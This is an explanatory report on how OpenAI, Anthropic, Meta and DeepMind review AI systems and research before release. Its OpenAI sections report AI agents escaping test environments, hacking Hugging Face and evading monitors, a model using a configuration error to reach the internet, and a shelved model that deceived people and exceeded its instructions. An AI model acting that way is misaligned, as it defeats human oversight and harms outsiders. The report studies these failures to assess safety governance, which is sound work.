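OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that reviewed new AI systems before release. They set it up because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. Much of what the public knows about the board comes from two occasions when someone allegedly bypassed it.

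### The board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India without their knowledge. The joint board had not cleared the test, and OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it. This account comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

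Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the same incident when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk co-founded OpenAI, now runs a competitor, and accuses OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. Campbell did not think this model posed a significant risk, according to AIChief. She objected because the technology was becoming more powerful, and she wanted the company to get used to following its own safety procedures while mistakes still did little harm.

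OpenAI's directors seem to have heard late about the test in India. In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but he did not mention the test. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one of the three. Both claims come from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The test was one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

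These accounts agree that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval. If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft broke the joint procedure, and Altman's fault was keeping it from his directors. The joint board had little chance to stop Microsoft, which already had the model and did not ask for approval.

The other dispute reportedly concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, and his explanation did not match Altman's, according to Ratnam (2026) in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*.

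Murati testified under oath, and she had checked with Kwon, who was best placed to know what the lawyers had said. But Kwon's account comes through her, and Altman could have misunderstood his lawyers, though she evidently did not think so. The case also raises the question of who decides whether an improved version of an approved model needs another review. If the chief executive can settle this by citing legal advice that nobody else has seen, the board has very little power to refuse a release.

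### OpenAI's current process

OpenAI reviews its most advanced models under its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety framework that it first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The revised version has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because such a model could cause harm before release.

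Suppose a new model is much better than earlier ones at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's staff test it and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. The group considers how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or protecting it better.

The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject it. The advisory group therefore has formal power only to advise, which is the lowest of the four levels of authority.

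The group was not very independent in its original form either. Under the 2023 framework, the chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms and could overrule them, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. A member who kept recommending delays could reasonably worry about not being reappointed. One useful protection, which ETV Bharat quoted when OpenAI announced the framework, was that the group's reports went to the leadership and the board of directors at the same time. Executives therefore could not keep an unfavorable report from the directors, who could reverse a decision.

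The framework makes it somewhat harder for executives to ignore good advice, because OpenAI has promised not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. "Sufficiently" is open to broad interpretation, but an executive who wanted to release such a model against the group's advice would have to claim that the safeguards were sufficient, rather than that the product was worth the danger.

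### What the board committee can stop

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) explained that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its directors, has overseen major model releases since May 2024. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's powers matter more than the advisory group's because its members do not answer to the chief executive.

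The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, accepted the plan on several conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the for-profit company, and the committee is part of the Foundation. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, or halt a release, even when the release meets the company's own thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

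Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He is allowed to observe the company's board meetings but does not sit on the board, which gives him some distance from the business. But most of the Foundation's other directors were also directors of the company when the terms took effect.

On paper, this arrangement is much stronger than Google's or Microsoft's. If the advisory group objected to a launch and Altman overruled it, the committee could still stop the launch, and OpenAI would have trouble abolishing the committee without a fight with two state governments. But the committee depends on OpenAI's staff for evidence. Outside directors who meet occasionally are unlikely to discover for themselves that a test was badly designed or that a team left out an inconvenient result. During the GPT-4 episodes, the directors also had the authority to object,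 but they did not know there was anything to object to.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

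OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, a plan described in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company also made Astra less likely to help with attacks and monitored it for signs that it was getting past its safeguards. A bank's security team might have preferred the full version, since the skills that let a model break into a network also help defenders find vulnerabilities first. Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, admitted that the protections might sometimes "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

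The framework clearly affected this launch. OpenAI gave its own product a rating that made it more expensive to develop and harder to sell, when it could have kept saying that the evidence was uncertain. It had committed to the consequences of that rating before it knew which model would receive it.

It is much less clear who made the decision. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that Glaese and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to reporters, but it doesn't mention the advisory group or the board committee. The advisory group could have recommended limiting the cyber features as a condition of launch. The product team could equally have proposed the limit, knowing that the group would never accept an unrestricted launch.

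Readers can check more of the evidence behind a release than of the decision itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or evades monitoring, and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the card.

### The training pauses

OpenAI also stopped training its models twice that summer and autumn. A review before launch would not have been enough, because the problems started inside the company. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

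In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, which can also teach it to get around obstacles its developers wanted it to respect. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke publicly about the urgency of the safety work. The company described the pause as its own decision and the new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards.

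The tightening included new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Computing power is one of an AI company's largest expenses, and OpenAI could have used that capacity to train models or serve customers.

The other pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed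 training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

These tests gave OpenAI a better reason to resume than the passage of time alone. But the company designed the tests itself and decided that the results were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

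Neither press account of the restart credits the advisory group or the board committee. The committee's best-known power is over releases, and a training run is not a release. But agents that reach the internet during training can hurt outsiders just as a released product can, and the committee will miss this danger if it reviews models only when they are ready for customers.

### The warnings before the breach

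The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives repeated this account in a letter to Altman of 29 October, which Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

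If the account is right, this is the clearest case of OpenAI putting a launch date ahead of a safety objection. The employees were asking for better monitoring, which OpenAI paid for after the attack. They may have raised the concern informally rather than in a formal review, so the episode does not show that executives rejected advice from the advisory group.

The lawmakers mainly complained that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside the company.

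Outsiders cannot decide between these versions without knowing what the three people shared. A company that handles dangerous models needs rules about secrets, since a description of a security hole would help an attacker. The firings could still discourage other employees from speaking to outside experts, even about things that are not secret, because misjudging what is secret now seems likely to get them fired. OpenAI's directors should care about this too, because an employee who is afraid to talk to an outside researcher may also hesitate to tell a board committee that a safety report is wrong.

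The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI had announced six days earlier that training had resumed.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to go beyond its instructions to finish a task. If someone asked such a model to tidy up a shared folder, it might also delete a colleague's files and then report that everything had gone well.

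The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quotation in the title of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. CBS News attributes the decision not to release it to OpenAI and does not name a committee. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Employees use unreleased models for practical work, where a model that exceeds its instructions can also cause trouble.

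This decision is the best evidence that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI. The company had a finished model and a planned date, and it gave up the release for a reason that embarrassed it. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and Congress over its escaped agents, and releasing a less obedient model then would have been strange. The decision would be stronger evidence about the review process if OpenAI had made it without that pressure.

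GPT-6.1 Astra was refused release because of how it tended to behave, while the framework's thresholds measure what a model is able to do. A model can meet the safeguard requirements for every capability threshold and still be too unreliable to release. The 2025 terms gave the board committee the power to halt a launch in this situation, even when the thresholds would permit it. The committee may have used that power, threatened to use it, or learned of the decision after the executives had made it, which would not reflect badly on anyone if they all agreed.

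Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for what he called a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. His objection holds even if every decision in 2026 was correct, because a company that is free to withhold a dangerous model is also free to release one, and the public would have to live with the result.

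### Changes since October 2026

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. In late September it went further, proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework that would turn the idea into rules.

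OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolated environments with no live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. By 18 November the company reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence that a model behaves well throughout its training.

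This fixes a serious weakness in a process built around launches. Under the new rules, a model like the one that reached the internet in September should be reviewed long before a customer sees it. The company also relies less on any single barrier. It now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, because the Hugging Face attack showed that isolation can fail.

The same document is vaguer about the reviewers. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. "May" could mean that minor decisions don't need a meeting of senior people, which would be sensible with reviews at three stages. Read strictly, though, it lets the company decide which cases the advisory group sees. In the 2025 description, the group reviewed whether safeguards were sufficient, with no "may" attached.

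OpenAI has offered some evidence that its new monitoring works. When it replayed the Hugging Face attack, the monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach, which would have left plenty of time to shut the agents down. But the engineers knew about the attack when they built the monitors, and the next attack will probably look different.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

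Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Former OpenAI employees founded the company, and staff still move between the two companies. Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI's head of preparedness, joined from Anthropic in February 2026.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer than OpenAI's framework about who makes the decision. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities and, if the model needed stronger protection, another on its safeguards. The reports went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decided together. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the reports and any feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake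 in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

The officer had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the policy required the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's. It did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed. The officer was also an insider. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he was helping to judge models in which he had a professional stake. The trustees were more independent, but they received only information about a release and had no vote on it. Their influence came from choosing directors, which is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

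Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was rewritten around regular risk reports and public plans for safety work. It also dropped the promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

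The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company does little good if less careful companies carry on and overtake it. Google DeepMind's framework makes a similar allowance for what competitors have already released. The argument has some force, but the change means that the person who has to object can no longer cite a published promise. Google's decision to drop its exclusions had the same effect. If the officer finds the safeguards inadequate, a colleague can now answer that a competitor is only a few months behind, which was usually plausible in 2026.

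After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal. A policy that concentrates on whether to develop or release a model could miss a badly set up evaluation, even if the officer read the final report carefully.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with written reviews by METR and by an internal team that looks for holes in the company's safety arguments. Readers could see what the reviewers thought of both the reasoning and the conclusion, whereas OpenAI's release announcements did not show this kind of internal disagreement. However, the internal reviewers worked for Anthropic, and the report covered a model that customers had been using for months, so the reviews came after the company had decided to release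 it.

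## Meta's research review and product risk review

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, set up an ethics review for its research after an experiment on its users caused an outcry in 2014. It also reviews new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch, and the US government requires it to check them for privacy risks.

### The emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 users. Mike Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, later explained in *Research at Facebook* that studies in 2011 had suggested friends' happy posts made people feel bad, and the company wanted to check.

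Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock taught at Cornell University, and Guillory was Hancock's graduate student when the experiment ran.

Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and classed negative posts the same way. It then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each post of the targeted type had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden in any given view of the feed. Users could still see the hidden posts on their friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

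To separate the effect of losing emotional posts from the effect of losing posts of any kind, the researchers gave each experiment its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiments needed separate control groups because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and 22.4% contained a negative one. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts therefore removed about 4.7% of the feed, while hiding a tenth of the negative posts removed about 2.2%.

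The researchers then counted the emotional words in what users wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words and more positive ones, by similar amounts. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people.

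Word counts are also a rough measure of mood. The software would count "happy" as positive in "I am not happy", according to *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*. The study is therefore weak evidence that Facebook made anyone sadder. But a tiny average change could hide a larger one among people who were already depressed. The paper mentions no attempt to exclude vulnerable users or teenagers, which an IRB could have demanded if it had seen the plan in advance.

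Cornell said the experiment took place before anyone consulted an institutional review board. The university's board then decided that the project fell outside its programme for protecting human subjects, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. University scientists could therefore help plan an experiment on people without their own board's approval, as long as a company carried it out.

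The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. This is weak consent, because the users did not know about the experiment and had no chance to decline it.

The journal, *PNAS*, had a policy of following the Common Rule, but the rule did not bind Facebook, a private company, and the editors accepted the paper. In July 2014 the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a notice that warned readers about the paper without retracting it. In it, editor-in-chief Inder Verma stood by the decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal had received the paper 21 months after the experiment, so refusing to publish it would not have protected the participants.

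### The review that Facebook built

Schroepfer announced new rules in October 2014. He said Facebook should have considered methods other than an experiment, asked more senior people to review the plan, and explained the study better when it came out. He did not mention asking users for consent, which had been one of the journal's main concerns.

By 2016 the company had a more settled procedure. Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, who both worked at Facebook, described it in a law review article, and Jackman gave a shorter account in *Research review at Facebook* (2016).

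New employees learned the company's rules on privacy and access to data, and anyone who did research also took a course on the review process. A researcher then had to propose each project to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve a routine product test, such as changing the colour of a button.

The lead had to send a project to a group of five experts if the project studied a particular population, such as people of a certain age, or a deeply personal subject. For example, Facebook studied how to help users through a breakup and how to prevent suicides. The lead could also send the group any other project, and Jackman wrote that Facebook preferred to send too many rather than too few.

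The five were all employees, with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. They weighed the likely benefits for users and for general knowledge against risks such as leaks of personal data or harm to vulnerable people. They often asked other specialists for advice, some of them outside the company. They also considered whether users would expect Facebook to use their data in this way, according to Consumerist's *Facebook Now Has An Internal Panel Reviewing Research On You* (2016). A former manager of Stanford University's IRB ran the process.

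A study could start only when the whole group agreed that its benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible harms. An IRB needs only a majority to approve a study, so on paper one member of Facebook's group could block a study that an IRB would have approved. Jackman does not say whether an executive could overrule the group, and she gives no example of a study that it stopped.

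The research leads may have mattered more than the group, because they decided which projects it saw. For example, a careful lead would have sent the emotional contagion study to the group because it dealt with emotions. But the paper also presents the experiment as one of the tests that Facebook continually ran to find out which posts people wanted to see, and a lead who thought of it that way could have approved it as routine.

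### Why Facebook did not copy an IRB

Rey Junco, a professor at Iowa State University, objected that the reviewers depended on Facebook for their jobs. "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired," he said, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s Rules for Experimenting on You*. The Benton Institute noted that Facebook also declined to name the five members, so outsiders could not check their qualifications or employers.

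When Facebook announced the first version of its review, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer also asked, in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies* (2014), whether the reviewers had any training in research ethics and whether a data scientist could appeal an arbitrary refusal. The 2016 procedure answered the question about training, at least for the research leads. Meyer also pointed out that IRBs are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, and feared that Facebook was copying an unhealthy system without much thought.

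Schroepfer's suggestion that Facebook should have avoided an experiment alarmed her most. Experiments are the best way to identify causes, and they are not always riskier than observing what people do. Suppose Facebook notices that teenagers who use a certain feature are more anxious. The feature may be making them anxious, or anxious teenagers may like it more. An experiment could show whether the feature causes the anxiety, and a review that discouraged experiments could leave a harmful feature in place.

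Meyer also questioned a rule that required further review whenever Facebook worked with academics. Involving academics makes a study more likely to be published, and so more likely to cause another scandal, but no more dangerous for users. The rule may therefore have protected Facebook more than the people in its studies.

Jackman and Kanerva argued that existing research guidelines do not always cover the questions industry researchers face, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. They wanted each company to design a process for its own circumstances. Jackman also said that much of Facebook's research was the kind university boards generally exempt.

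Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond IRBs* (2017), by the organisers of a 2015 workshop on the subject, gives more reasons. It says a company would find it hard to reproduce a university board whose decisions are final and whose members are tenured professors. It also says companies have legitimate concerns about showing trade secrets to outsiders. Individual consent works in a clinical trial but becomes unworkable when a database covers millions of people.

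These are good reasons not to copy every IRB procedure, but they do not explain why the group had no outside member. An outsider can sign a confidentiality agreement, and Facebook already consulted outside experts on some studies. Garfinkel (2017), in *Beyond IRBs*, was more pessimistic about companies policing their own data research. He argued that self-regulation rarely protects the weaker side when power is very unequal, and that its failure in the 1950s and 1960s led to the Common Rule.

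Facebook also kept the right to veto or edit papers that outside academics wrote using its data, according to Bloomberg's *If You're a Facebook User, You're a Research Subject*. None of the professors Bloomberg interviewed knew of a paper that Facebook had blocked, but many thought the arrangement led academics to propose subjects the company was less likely to challenge. A social scientist who had worked at Facebook said that only very positive stories came out. Studies that academics are afraid to propose are harder for reporters to document than Google's edits to its scientists' papers, which left a trail of drafts and emails.

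### The legal duty to review products

Meta reviews product changes separately from its research. It is legally required to carry out part of the product review, whereas Google and Microsoft started their AI reviews voluntarily.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has supervised Meta's handling of personal information since an agreement in 2012. In 2019 the FTC accused the company, then called Facebook, of breaking that agreement and imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order. The order requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and to document its decisions. An independent assessor must examine the company's privacy programme every two years.

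Meta would break the order if it stopped reviewing products for privacy, so the privacy review is much harder to abolish than a voluntary committee. The assessor can also check the documents, much as federal inspectors can read an IRB's minutes. But the assessor examines the programme as a whole and does not approve individual launches, so Meta still decides whether a product is ready.

The FTC's order is about privacy, so it also leaves out many of the harms that Meta's products can cause. For example, an Instagram filter that makes teenagers' skin look flawless might collect no new data but still make some of them hate how they look. Meta has reviewed products for some of these other risks, including harm to minors, violent content and false information.

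### Automating up to 90% of risk assessments

Until 2025, people carried out almost all of Meta's product risk reviews, and an update could not reach billions of users until they approved it. That May, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments, according to internal documents obtained by the broadcaster NPR. Meta had been introducing the new system through April and May.

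Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. It usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists requirements for dealing with them. The team must verify that it has met these requirements before launching the product. Microsoft's questionnaire, by contrast, does not replace the specialists who examine generative AI products before launch.

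Suppose an Instagram team wants to let people share their location with friends. The software might sensibly require the team to turn the feature off by default and let users choose who sees them. A human reviewer might also think of a woman whose violent former partner is still on her list of friends. The software can flag that danger only if the questionnaire covers it or the system's developers anticipated it, and the team might not think of it either.

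Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams want more feedback. The product teams decide when to ask for it. A team may fail to recognise a new risk and so not know that it needs help, or it may recognise the risk but prefer not to ask, because Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. He accepted that automation could make reviews more efficient, but thought too much of it would make them worse. A current employee who worked close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

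Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. It also said it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. However, the internal documents showed that the company was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, and it would be hard to describe all of those decisions as low-risk.

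Meta's case has some merit. Katie Harbath, a former member of Facebook's public policy staff, told NPR that automated systems could cut duplicated work, provided that people check them. Reviewers who spend less time approving minor changes, such as new button colours, have more time for features that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone stalk a teenager. The plan would work well if the software reliably recognised risky projects and sent them to a person, but Meta has left much of that choice to the team that wants to launch.

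Meta's audits could show how well the software works, but Allyn and Bond don't report how often the auditors disagreed with it. If the auditors find a mistake after launch, some users will already have been exposed to it. In October 2025 Meta also laid off some of its risk review staff, leaving fewer people to examine difficult projects or check the software's work.

The FTC's order may not prevent any of this, because a questionnaire and an automated decision produce plenty of documentation even when the reasoning behind them is poor. European users may have more protection, because decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to protect users from harmful content and respect their privacy.

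### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published details of a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. It was more than 200 pages long, and Meta confirmed it was genuine. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

*Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, says Meta's rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. A chatbot could praise a child's body, even that of a shirtless eight-year-old, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

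The rules banned hate speech but allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added a disclaimer. The rules were stricter about sexual pictures of Taylor Swift. If a user asked for a picture of her topless and covering her breasts with her hands, the chatbot could show her holding an enormous fish instead.

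Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies. He said Meta should never have allowed such conversations and acknowledged that it had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had pointed out, and it refused to provide the updated document.

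The next day Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into whether Meta's AI products harmed children and whether the company had misled people about them, according to his office's *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025). Meta later limited teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that a spokeswoman admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new limits "interim changes".

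Stone's explanation does little to excuse the reviewers. If the passages were mistakes, staff from three departments approved the document without catching them. If someone wrote them deliberately, the reviewers either agreed with them or failed to stop them. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the reporting does not show who read which page or whether anybody objected.

Review by several departments is a good safeguard only if each one really checks. Suppose each of three departments has a 30% chance of missing a bad rule. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3%. If two of them skim the document because they expect the third to read it closely, the chance rises to nearly 30%, even though all three still sign the approval. Independent reviewers can also miss a bad rule if each checks something different. A lawyer may check whether the rule is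 legal and an engineer whether a chatbot can follow it, but neither may feel responsible for asking whether an adult should talk to a child the way the rule allows.

The document's purpose may have made this worse. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. Reviewers were therefore deciding what Meta could tolerate, and a distasteful example is easier to approve when it only has to be acceptable.

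*Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the campaign group EPIC, uses the chatbot failures to argue against automating risk assessments. EPIC doubted that AI could overcome the company's flawed policies. That worry is reasonable, because software that checks a chatbot against a bad rule will approve any chatbot that follows it. But people approved these rules, including the person responsible for ethics, so keeping human reviewers would not have been enough. A child safety specialist with the power to refuse any rule about minors might have done better, because they would have had far fewer pages to review and a clear duty to do so.

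## Review boards with outside members

Everyone in Facebook's research review group worked for Facebook. DeepMind's health unit, Google, and Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to the police, each asked a board with outside members to examine its work. All three boards could only advise, but they differed greatly in what they could see and what they could tell the public.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel

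When DeepMind launched its health unit in February 2016, it also announced a panel of independent reviewers. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), had already given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. Many people worried that the records would end up with Google, which belonged to the same corporate group as DeepMind.

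Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, picked the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, and they elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair. According to the panel's first annual report (2017), members signed no confidentiality agreement, chose what to investigate, and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They were unpaid, as a sign of independence, but DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts, and covered the difference when it spent £59,315.

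Huppert wrote in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, his later account of the panel, that its members only had to publish a report every year and that DeepMind had no say in the report's contents. He added that they could see any information they wanted except confidential patient data.

The budget let the reviewers buy expertise that they lacked. They invited three companies to bid for a security check of Streams and hired First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on the work and visited the data centre. The analysts found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published their reports. Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit. He recalls that it declined because it knew its software was secure.

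The panel was less strict in its 2018 follow-up. It said DeepMind had dealt with the weaknesses, although DeepMind, in its own list printed just above that statement, still described several fixes as "planned".

### The Royal Free's patient records

The panel also hired a lawyer to examine the transfer of patient records. Under British data law, a controller decides how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind was only a processor and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. Any illegality in using the records for testing was therefore the hospital's responsibility, and the panel declined to comment on it further. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act.

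The legal opinion was sound on the question the panel asked, but a company can act badly without breaking the law. The panel could also have said whether DeepMind should have accepted five years of records on 1.6 million people to test an app for one condition. The only concern the panel listed about the arrangement was that the original agreement had been unclear, which DeepMind and the hospital had since corrected.

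Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data. They also said it had focused on what doctors and nurses wanted and had given too little thought to being accountable to patients and the public.

The panel's report also called for a way to test software without compromising patient information. Privacy campaigners at medConfidential objected that such methods already existed and that DeepMind had not used any of them. Powles and Hodson (2018), who had published a critical study of the deal, complained that DeepMind claimed an audit could verify who had looked at the data but had rebuffed their attempts to obtain one. The panel's members had access because Suleyman had chosen them, and DeepMind's best-informed critics did not have the same access.

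### The panel's warning about Alphabet

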